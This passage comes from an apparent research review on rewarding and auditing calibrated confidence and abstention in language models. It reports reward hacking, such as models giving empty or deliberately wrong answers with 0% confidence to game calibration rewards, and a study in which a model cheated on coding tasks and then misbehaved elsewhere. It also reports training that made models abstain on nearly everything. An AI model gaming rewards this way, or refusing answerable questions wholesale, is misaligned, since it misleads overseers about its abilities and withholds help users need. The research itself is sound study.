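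Reward models can favor vagueness as well as confidence. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of replies in which one version exaggerated a superficial feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Across the features they studied, the reward models scored the exaggerated version higher more than 60% of the time. A vague reply can sound confident while making few claims that a grader could mark wrong, so penalizing words such as "perhaps" would miss some of the hedging.

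Moon gives an example of training that produced blanket doubt. He trained three copies of the released OLMo 3 7B model to state confidence levels that matched adjusted estimates of their chance of being right. Two copies learned to report 29% confidence for about 99% of answers. On average, the three copies' overconfidence fell by about 50 percentage points and their squared error by about 0.30, so a rubric based on either measure would have shown a large improvement. But their stated confidence was much worse than the adjusted estimates at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which used 14 different confidence levels.

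### How OpenAI ranks the outcomes

A developer's guidance on model behavior can help a rubric writer decide which outcomes should score highest. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, published in May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

Later editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* kept the general idea. The October 2025 edition lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from mistakes such as giving an incorrect medication dose. According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 edition ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it has no numbers.

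In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The honesty value requires a model to admit doubt, but it does not by itself settle whether a hedged guess is better than no answer. The May 2024 ranking is more specific, placing "no answer" below a hedged right answer and above a hedged wrong one.

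Even the five-part ranking from 2024 leaves a rubric writer with a lot to decide. Both columns of scores below follow it exactly.

| Outcome | Rubric A | Rubric B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right answer | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Confident wrong answer | −1 | −1 |

Under Rubric A, a model gets the best expected score by declining below a 10% chance of being right, hedging between 10% and 90%, and answering confidently above 90%. Under Rubric B, hedging is never the best choice, because a hedge gives up half the reward for a right answer and removes only a tenth of the penalty for a wrong one. The model should decline below 50% and answer confidently above it. Two developers could therefore both follow OpenAI's ranking and train models that differ greatly in how often they hedge.

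### Scoring content and confidence separately

A rubric that gives one overall mark can't show whether a reply lost points for being wrong or for sounding unsure. Separate clauses for correctness and expressed uncertainty show which it was, though each clause takes extra work.

| Clause for the grader | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Compare the main claim with the reference answer, and ignore phrases such as "I think" or "definitely" | A check that the grader really ignores them |
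| Record each reply as right, wrong or no answer, and apply the published penalty for errors | A rule for unclear replies and a decision about the penalty |
| Score the stated probability with the quadratic rule | A probability for every answer, and enough answers to judge calibration |
| Credit a caveat only if it names a gap on the expert's list, and deduct a point if the list is empty | Expert time for every question |

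The first clause works best on short factual answers. In a medical or scientific answer, "may cause" and "causes" are different claims, so a grader who ignores every cautious word will accept statements that are too strong. The rubric has to distinguish doubt about whether the answer is correct from uncertainty that is part of the correct answer.

Grading right, wrong and absent answers separately is the cheapest change, since the SimpleQA instructions already do this and a developer can recalculate the score at any penalty without running the model again. Graders must agree on what counts as declining to answer, which a later section discusses. Testing new prompts or methods costs more. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on model usage for their experiment with four frontier models.

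A rubric needs a content score as well as a probability score. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only false answers, state 0% confidence in each, and have no calibration error. It would also get a perfect quadratic score of 1, while a model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% on every answer would average 0.84. Publishing the content and probability scores side by side prevents the first model from looking better.

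Asking for a probability can also miss overconfidence in the wording that users read. A model might report 60% when a test asks for a number, yet write "The answer is definitely Canberra" in an ordinary conversation. A second grader can read the reply without the number and estimate how sure it sounds. This means grading every reply twice, and people would have to check some of the estimates, because readers differ on how likely "probably" is.

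## Setting and describing the reward in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning reward changes a model's weights directly, whereas a grader's marks influence which model a developer releases. Developers choose what to reward and, separately, what to tell the model about it in the prompt. Changing the reward has made stated confidence much more accurate, but training a model to follow a penalty or threshold written in its prompt has worked less well.

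### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 whether the model says it is 55% or 100% sure, so the reward gives it no direct incentive to state one confidence level over another.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, with an average gap of 37 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. A model that always reported 100% confidence would have the same gap, and nearly all of this model's confidence figures were between 90% and 100%. On six other sets of questions, it was right 53.9% of the time with a gap of 46 points, which again matches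 constant certainty.

Damani and colleagues asked this model for its confidence only after training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, asked for it during training too, but one of their rewards depended only on correctness. That reward generally produced more overconfidence than the ones that scored confidence.

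Leaving stated confidence out of the reward doesn't explain why the confidence numbers end up high instead of scattered. Models may keep the overconfidence they had before this training. Training also reinforces whole replies, so if right answers tend to come with higher stated confidence, reinforcing them will also make high numbers more common.

### Subtracting a Brier penalty

The method that Damani and colleagues propose, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the usual reward. Write y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence. The reward is

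y − (q − y)².

If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so an honest report earns p² and any other report earns less. Because p² rises with p, the model also earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

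| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model switched to an answer with only a 30% chance of being right and reported that honestly, it would expect just 0.09.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward by averaging the score on the threshold exam described earlier over all thresholds with equal weight. When they gave more weight to thresholds near the two ends, they got a logarithmic rule. Tan and colleagues proved that every reward that encourages both honest confidence and the best possible answer comes from such an average. The designer chooses the weights and can add one fixed amount for right answers and another, no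 larger, for wrong ones.

The Brier version never rewards a model for getting worse, but it rewards improvement only slightly on the questions where the model is weakest. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected right-or-wrong reward but only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward. Raising it from 80% to 90% also adds 0.10 to the right-or-wrong reward, but adds 0.17 to the RLCR reward.

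### Penalties that make wrong answers pay

A developer interested only in calibration might drop the reward for correctness and keep the Brier penalty. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is then −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right and 0 for one that is certain to be wrong. The easiest way to get a perfect score is to give a false answer and report 0% confidence, as Kalai and colleagues' imaginary model does. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward, their model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

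Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the penalty is logarithmic. An honest report then has an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

When the model has a 50% chance of being right (p = 0.5), the expected reward for honesty is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up. Tan and colleagues calculate that this happens whenever p is below about 0.65. Doubling the Brier penalty causes the same problem when p is below 0.5, because the expected reward for honesty becomes 2p² − p, which is negative in that range.

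Damani and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. The logarithmic version violates this condition badly at low confidence. When a reply states 1% confidence, a right answer earns 1 + ln 0.01, or about −3.6, while a wrong one earns about −0.01.

To test whether models exploit such rewards, Tan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on several sets of questions. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some of the source paragraphs removed, and on the easiest problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

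| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| With doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| With logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| With logarithmic penalty cut to about a fifth | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% |

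With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this difference, because giving up raises the expected reward only when the model is likely to be wrong. Some replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Models don't always learn to give up in training, even when giving up would earn more reward. On the hardest problems in the mathematics set BigMath, the model was right about 32% of the time under the ordinary reward and just as often under the doubled Brier penalty, although giving up would have earned more on most of them. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the logarithmic penalty. In a small guessing game, the model chose an invalid option almost every time. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version was right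 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Their test questions came with all the necessary evidence, so the results don't rule out some giving up on harder questions.

A developer can avoid the risk by using the ordinary Brier penalty, or by scaling down the logarithmic penalty and limiting confidence to a range that excludes the extremes. Some rewards penalize confidence that is 10 points too high more than confidence that is 10 points too low, and others do the reverse, although honesty is best under all of them. Tan and colleagues found that the trained models' errors generally leaned in the direction that was penalized less. Training with their most cautious reward also produced a score of only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems, even though it never gives credit for wrong answers. This may be because it gives about half as much incentive as the Brier version to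 improve on very hard questions.

### Calibration inside and outside the training task

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

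| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA gap | Accuracy elsewhere | Gap elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward and classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

Compared with the ordinary reward, RLCR nearly eliminated the gap on the kind of question the model was trained on and more than halved it on other kinds. It also made confidence more informative. Given one right and one wrong answer from the unfamiliar sets, the RLCR model gave the right one more confidence 68% of the time, compared with 50%, chance level, under the ordinary reward.

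A gap of 21 points is still large. The RLCR model's confidence scores could also be inconsistent on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the model's confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt used in ordinary training. Its prompt asks the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues found that asking the ordinarily trained model for this analysis reduced its gap on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model's gap was 9 points even when they told it to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

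Later work found a larger drop in accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics sets, including competition problems, and six sets of other questions. Their own method, RL-ARC, also has the model report its confidence in its reasoning.

| Model and reward | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics gap | Accuracy elsewhere | Gap elsewhere |
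|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, right or wrong | 56.9% | 40 points | 47.6% | 50 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 22 points | 46.0% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 18 points | 47.3% | 16 points |
| Qwen3-8B, right or wrong | 66.6% | 32 points | 47.2% | 48 points |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 16 points | 51.0% | 22 points |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 15 points | 51.6% | 17 points |
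| Llama-8B, right or wrong | 59.5% | 35 points | 40.5% | 53 points |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 29 points | 42.1% | 28 points |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 25 points | 43.3% | 19 points |

RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy in mathematics by more than 7 points. Damani and colleagues had found almost no drop on easier mathematics sets, which fits the idea that the reward provides too little incentive on hard problems.

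RL-ARC recovered some of that accuracy, but its reward no longer pays for strict honesty. When an answer is wrong, it subtracts a penalty for confidence in the reasoning. When the answer is right, it subtracts a penalty for any difference between confidence in the reasoning and confidence in the answer. The model therefore gains by lowering both numbers. If both penalties have a weight of 1, the best stated confidence in the answer is

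p/[1 + p(1 − p)],

which is 40% for a true chance of 50% and 69% for a true chance of 80%. Smaller weights shrink this distortion but don't remove it. Some of RL-ARC's advantage on unfamiliar questions may come from lowering every number, which helps when a model is overconfident. On the Llama model, the gap there fell from 28 to 19 points, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than under RLCR. On Qwen3-8B, the separation did improve.

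Wu, Liu and colleagues tested whether calibration learned in mathematics carries over to facts. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for calibration on mathematics and compared it with the same model trained with an ordinary reward. On 100 very hard problems, their model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 18 points, compared with 56 for the other model, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On SimpleQA, the factual test described earlier, training reduced this gap from 82 points to 46. They describe this as on par with leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose gap was 45. But their model was right only about 6% of the time on SimpleQA, so it still claimed about 50% confidence on average. The skill did transfer in part, because the model's confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

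They also tried measuring confidence without asking the model to state it, using the critic, a second network that some training algorithms include to predict how much reward a reply will earn. On the hard mathematics problems, the critic's predictions had a gap of only 6 points, the smallest of any method tested. On SimpleQA, the gap was 67 points, so this approach transferred worse than training the model to report a number.

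### Keeping the penalty away from the answer

A model can't earn a better calibration score by giving a worse answer if the penalty applies only to the confidence statement. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that accuracy suffers because updates that improve calibration conflict with updates that improve accuracy. Their method rewards the words of the reasoning separately from the words that state confidence. Damani and colleagues tested a simpler version by applying the Brier penalty only to the analysis and confidence of a model already trained for accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the gap was 8 points on HotpotQA and 25 elsewhere. This version prevented the collapse, although RLCR was still better calibrated.

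Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. After the model writes its answer, ConfTuner reads the probability the model gives to each possible confidence figure from 0 to 100. It then calculates the average squared error across those figures. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model gives a 70% probability to writing "90" and 30% to writing "50". The loss is

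0.7 × 0.9² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.642.

Training makes the model more likely to write numbers with a lower expected loss. If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes 67. Li and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the model learns to write the available number closest to the answer's chance of being right. This method requires knowing only whether each answer was right, not how confident the model should have been.

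They trained three models on HotpotQA. The last two columns average the gaps on four unfamiliar sets.

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Elsewhere before | Elsewhere after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 points | 4 points | 23 points | 13 points |
| Ministral 8B | 68 points | 10 points | 38 points | 21 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63 points | 42 points | 31 points | 25 points |

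The gains were much smaller for Qwen, the model family on which RLCR did so well, and its gap on school mathematics problems didn't change. This shows that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration, since the training may not get close to the best strategy. It isn't a direct comparison of the methods, because the two papers used different training and test questions. Models that ConfTuner trained on percentages also became better at choosing between "high", "medium" and "low" confidence.

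### Training with the penalty or threshold in the prompt

RLCR scores the confidence a model reports, and the user can decide afterwards whether that confidence is high enough. Some researchers have instead tried to train the model to make this decision, so that it abstains more often when told about a severe penalty than a mild one. In these experiments, the prompt describes the reward accurately, and when the description changes, the reward changes to match.

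Before settling on their Brier reward, Wu, Liu and colleagues drew a random threshold t for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The reward followed the exam rule described earlier, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model abstained more overall as training went on, but how often it abstained barely depended on the threshold. It abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

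The random penalties may explain the excess refusals. The penalty reaches 99 at a threshold of 99% and keeps growing above it. If every threshold between 0% and 100% is equally likely, the average penalty is infinite. A model that ignored the stated threshold would therefore do best by refusing nearly everything.

Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with training a separate model for each penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used Qwen3.5-4B and difficult competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The model trained without a penalty was wrong 11.4% of the time and almost never abstained. The model trained with a penalty of 10 was wrong 2.75% of the time and abstained on 34.4% of the problems. Per 100 problems, it gave about 26 fewer right answers and about 9 fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade if a 10-point penalty reflects the real harm of an error,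 since the average score under that penalty rises from about −0.25 to 0.35.

The researchers then trained a single model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, chosen at random and stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that training partly treats the changing penalties as noise. The arithmetic supports this, because a model that ignores the prompt receives the same average reward as if the penalty were always 3.6.

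Separate models are less convenient, but a developer can combine them. Mohamadi and colleagues asked the most cautious model first and passed each problem a model abstained on to a less cautious one. Together, the models got 90.0% of the problems right with an average of 1.6 queries per problem. Separate models also scored higher than a model trained with an RLCR-style reward whenever errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high. They may be worth the inconvenience when a developer knows in advance how heavily to penalize errors. If users differ in how much an error matters to them, a stated probability is more flexible.

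Moon trained the released OLMo 3 model to follow a confidence threshold using example replies instead of a reward. The training used 2,276 trivia questions, each with several prompts. When the prompt gave no scoring rule, the example reply was always an answer. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, the example reply was an answer if an adjusted estimate of the model's chance of being right was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

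The model didn't learn a general rule. On new questions, it answered 31% of the time at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. It answered 1% of the time at 75%. When Moon put the line "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93% to 94% of the time at that same threshold. The line has nothing to do with confidence or scoring, yet it almost eliminated the abstention that training had produced.

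Training on four thresholds fixed part of the problem. The new version answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But the request for brevity again raised its answer rate to 93%. The model had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt rather than to apply any threshold it was given. OLMo 3 may also be a hard case, because it was rarely confident enough to answer under the 90% rule, so nearly all its training examples for that rule were abstentions. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose average score at the unseen 75% threshold, with a penalty of 3 for errors, rose from −0.05 to 0.09.

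### How models stop answering altogether

Penalizing errors can make a model abstain on everything. In another of Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments, a small model trained on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 did this. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only about 10% by step 300. It still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones.

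Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why a model may not recover even when answering would pay. Let a be the chance that the model attempts an answer, and L the penalty for an error. The expected reward is a[p − L(1 − p)]. Training adjusts the log-odds of answering, and the strength of that adjustment is proportional to

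a(1 − a)[p − L(1 − p)].

Early in training, p is low and the bracket is negative, so the model learns to answer less often. The factor a(1 − a) then shrinks, from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. If p later rises enough to make answering worthwhile, this smaller factor makes the push to answer more often about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model still answered half the time.

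Developers often add a second term to the training objective that penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. The same shrinking factor weakens this term, so it can't reliably pull the model back. Che and colleagues find that the model drifts more and more slowly toward answering nothing. It can still escape, but only after an extremely long time.

A model that rarely answers also gets little useful training. Many training methods compare several replies to the same question and reinforce the better ones. With 32 replies per question, the number Damani and colleagues used, a model that answers 1% of the time would abstain in all 32 on about 72% of questions. The replies to each of those questions all earn the same reward, so the algorithm learns nothing from them.

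This collapse differs from the one caused by a badly designed calibration reward. With a Brier penalty alone, giving up is the best strategy, so the developer has to change the reward. Answering may be the better strategy under an error penalty, but training can get stuck before the model learns to answer. Starting with a small penalty and raising it as accuracy improves might help, though none of the experiments described here tested that.

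### Changing only the description

Training with a reward can improve a model's calibration even when the prompt doesn't describe the reward. The RLCR prompts asked for an answer, an analysis of possible mistakes and a confidence between 0 and 1, but never mentioned points or penalties. The Pittsburgh students who learned about the payment rule only through feedback were in a similar position, but their reports became less truthful, while the model's became more truthful. The students saw feedback on only ten rounds, whereas the training algorithm averaged over thousands of questions, which makes the advantage of honest reports much easier to detect.

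None of the calibration experiments described here kept the reward fixed during training and varied only what the prompt said about it. When Wu, Liu and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues changed the stated threshold or penalty, they changed the reward to match. Moon varied the wording alone, but only after training. So these experiments can't show whether a model trained with the Brier reward would turn out differently if its prompts described that reward or falsely claimed that only correct answers count.

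The nearest evidence comes from research on inoculation prompting, in which researchers add text to the training prompts permitting or requesting an unwanted behavior. The aim is to stop the model from showing that behavior once the text is removed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the researchers kept the reward the same but told the model in the training prompts that this kind of cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved far less elsewhere.

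A model trained with prompts that say "you lose points for overconfidence" might learn to be cautious only when it sees such a warning, much as Moon's model abstained only under familiar wording. The warning could also help by making cautious replies more common early in training, which would give the reward more of them to reinforce. To distinguish these effects, researchers could train three copies of one model with the same Brier reward, using prompts that describe the reward accurately for one copy, prompts that describe it falsely for another and prompts that don't mention it for the third. They would then test all three copies with and without each description.

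## Testing for distortion and correcting it

To check whether respondents distort their reports, a tester can ask about events whose odds the respondents already know, or compare answers to identical questions under different instructions. A good audit includes both. A tester who finds a distortion can sometimes measure and correct it, although the correction may not work for other prompts or questions.

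### Setting up the audit

An audit should begin with questions for which the respondent knows the correct probability, like those about the Pittsburgh urns. If the reported probability differs from the known one, ignorance of the odds can't explain the difference. The same questions work for models, since a prompt can state the odds.

When a test uses questions that nobody can answer, the true probability of a correct guess may not be what the tester assumes. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 models 50 four-option questions of this kind, including one about the color of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on April 1, 2026. Strong models tended to report 25% confidence, which would be right for a blind guess, but they were correct far more often, probably because some options sounded more likely than others. If a random draw decides which of the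 four options is correct, the tester knows that the chance is exactly 25%.

The tester should change only the instructions, because otherwise a difference in reported uncertainty might come from harder questions. A model can answer the same question under every set of instructions, since each request can start a new conversation. People remember their earlier answers, so the tester has to assign people to different instructions at random.

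One version of the instructions should omit any mention of scoring, to show how many false reports would occur anyway. In Pittsburgh, about a fifth of the first estimates were false under such instructions.

If respondents may decline to answer, the tester should vary the threshold and the offer of abstention separately. For a model, the tester could write prompts with no scoring rule or with a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%, and run each with and without a line offering "I abstain" as a reply. A tester who added the rule and the line together might credit the rule with an increase in abstention that came mostly from the line, as it did in Moon's experiment.

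Finally, when analyzing the results, the tester should check whether the respondent declined any question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one. The tester should also report average overconfidence separately from the respondent's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions under two stated thresholds, and 70% of its answers are right both times.

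| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 600 | 620 |
| Answered | 400 | 380 |
| Right | 280 | 266 |
| Wrong | 120 | 114 |
| Penalty per error | 1 | 9 |
| Score per question | +0.16 | −0.76 |
| Score if declining earns the threshold instead | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The model was less cautious than its decline rate of about 60% suggests. When the penalty for an error became nine times as large, it declined only 20 more questions. At the 90% threshold it would have scored 0 by declining everything, so answering lowered its score by 0.76 points per question.

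The last row uses the other version of the same rule, in which an error loses no points and declining earns partial credit. On that scale, the model's score rises from 0.58 to 0.82, but the score for declining every question rises more, from 0.50 to 0.90, so the increase doesn't show that the model improved. Any published score should therefore appear beside the score for declining every question.

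The model might have scored better by being more selective. Suppose that for 100 of the 400 questions it answered at the lower threshold, it had a 95% chance of being right. If it had answered only those 100 at the higher threshold, it would have earned, on average, 95 − 5 × 9 = 50 points, or +0.05 per question.

Totals can also hide inconsistent decisions. The model might have dropped 60 of the original 400 questions and answered 40 that it had previously declined, which also gives 380. The total fell as it should, but a respondent with a fixed estimate of its chances would not have started answering those 40 questions. The tester can check for random variation by running the 50% prompt twice. If the model answers about 40 questions in the second run that it declined in the first, the threshold probably isn't the cause.

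Using the same questions at both thresholds also makes small changes easier to detect. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each threshold, chance alone would typically move the difference between the two totals by about 22 questions. If both thresholds use the same 1,000 questions and 100 decisions change, chance would typically move it by about 10. A drop of 20 would then be borderline evidence of a real response, whereas with separate sets it could easily be due to chance.

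### Overconfidence and ranking

A respondent can have zero average overconfidence even when the confidence reported for each answer is unrelated to whether that answer is right. The tester therefore also needs a ranking measure, such as how often a right answer receives more confidence than a wrong one, though that measure also has a weakness.

Xia and colleagues included an estimator in their simulation whose confidence depended only on how hard each question was, not on the answer. Its calibration error was almost zero, and it gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 83% of the time.

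A model can therefore get a good ranking score just by recognizing easy questions. That is enough for deciding which questions to pass to a person, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question. A tester who cares about that choice should collect several answers to each question and check whether the model gives more confidence to the right answers than to the wrong ones.

A single combined score can't replace these measures, but it is useful when compared with a simple baseline. On a four-option question, someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% has an average squared error of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested did worse over the whole benchmark, although several of the five answered a reasonable share of questions correctly.

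### When the measurement changes the result

The way testers measure confidence can introduce distortions too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the confidence that models wrote out with token confidence, which is computed from the probabilities a model gives to the words of its answer. It tested 20 combinations of five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. To calculate token confidence, it changed only the text that preceded the answer and kept the answers, written confidence and correctness labels the same.

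| | After the question alone | After the prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average token confidence | 15% | 73% |
| Right answer ranked above wrong one, token confidence | 57% | 76% |
| Right answer ranked above wrong one, written confidence | 70% | 70% |

Written confidence appeared better than the other measure at picking out right answers when the question was used alone, but worse when the original prompt was used. Changing the text also moved the difference in calibration error between the two kinds of confidence by 29 points on average, almost as much as the average difference of 30 points after the question alone. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which kind was better calibrated.

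A likely reason is that chat models tend to answer a plain question in a full sentence, so the single word "Canberra" is an improbable reply even when the model would almost certainly name Canberra in its sentence. The results fit this explanation, because most of the improvement in ranking appeared when the researchers added an instruction to give only a short guess. Also asking for a probability had little consistent effect on ranking.

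The rule for marking answers also affected the results. Kim and Kang normally marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer or was part of it. In 15 of the combinations, they also tried requiring an exact match, which lowered accuracy from 49% to 39%. The stricter rule changed the comparison of calibration errors by 18 points with token confidence measured after the question alone, but by less than 1 point with the original prompt.

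When the researchers supplied an answer and asked the model only to write the probability that it was correct, two accepted forms of the same correct answer received confidence levels that differed by 11 points on average. Across all the question sets, a correct reference answer received only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. On the trivia questions, where the researchers could also supply a less usual form of the correct answer, the wrong answer received about 2 points more than that form. Someone who uses a model to check answers from elsewhere may therefore be measuring how familiar the wording is.

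These results come mainly from small models, but the shift was at least as large in four bigger models with up to 72 billion parameters. A published comparison should include the full text before the answer, the marking rule, and measures of both calibration and ranking.

### Deciding what counts as an abstention

The language-model grader and the phrase-searching program that Moon used often disagreed about replies in which a model avoided the question without admitting it.

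The choice of coding method had a large effect on scores. At a threshold of 75%, the two methods disagreed on 207 of 1,000 replies from the released OLMo 3 model. The grader coded 143 of these as abstentions and the program coded them as answers, while the other 64 were the reverse. The model scored −0.23 per question with the grader's coding, and −0.54 with the program's coding and the model's forced guesses in place of its actual replies. Moon calculates that the coding alone caused almost nine tenths of the difference. About a quarter of the 143 replies that only the grader coded as abstentions had hit the length limit, so a longer limit might have turned some of them into answers.

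The coding can reverse a conclusion. Moon asked whether models answered more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. With the language-model grader, they answered about 6 percentage points more often above the threshold. With the program, they answered an average of 3 points less often above it.

Moon then labeled 300 replies by hand, and a separate language model labeled them independently. On 60 replies where the grader and the program disagreed, the final labels matched the grader 87% of the time and the program 10% of the time. A random sample alone would have contained few of these disagreements, so an audit should deliberately include them. A second language-model grader agreed with the first about abstention on 97.5% of a larger sample, which suggests the program was the outlier.

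Models sometimes refuse for reasons other than doubt. In *Confidence Bench*, they declined many questions about the exact wording of books, mostly because of copyright. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored every refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, so that a model couldn't improve its score by refusing difficult questions. That rule is sensible for a ranking, but an audit of hedging should count declared abstentions, evasive replies, cut-off replies and policy refusals separately.

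### Reading a person's reports backwards

A tester who knows how someone reports known odds can use that pattern to infer what they believe about other events. In *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009), Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues developed this correction for people paid under a proper scoring rule. It followed an earlier method from Sonnemans and Offerman's *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (2001).

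Each person first reports probabilities for events with known odds, under the same payments as the real questions. The researcher fits a curve showing how the report depends on the known probability. For each real question, the researcher finds the person's report on the curve and reads off the probability that would have produced it.

The invented figures below are close to what someone would report if they were paid the quadratic score in money and their satisfaction grew with the square root of the payment.

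| Known probability | Report |
|---|---|
| 60% | 58% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 83% |

Suppose this person now reports a 70% chance that a party will win an election. That report lies five ninths of the way from 65% to 74%, so the corrected belief lies five ninths of the way from 70% to 80%:

70% + (5/9) × 10% ≈ 76%.

The researcher doesn't need to know why the person shades reports. The curve works whether the reason is risk aversion or a dislike of seeing a low payment beside one outcome. But it assumes that the person shades a report about an election the same way they shade a report about dice. It also recovers only the person's belief, which may still be wrong.

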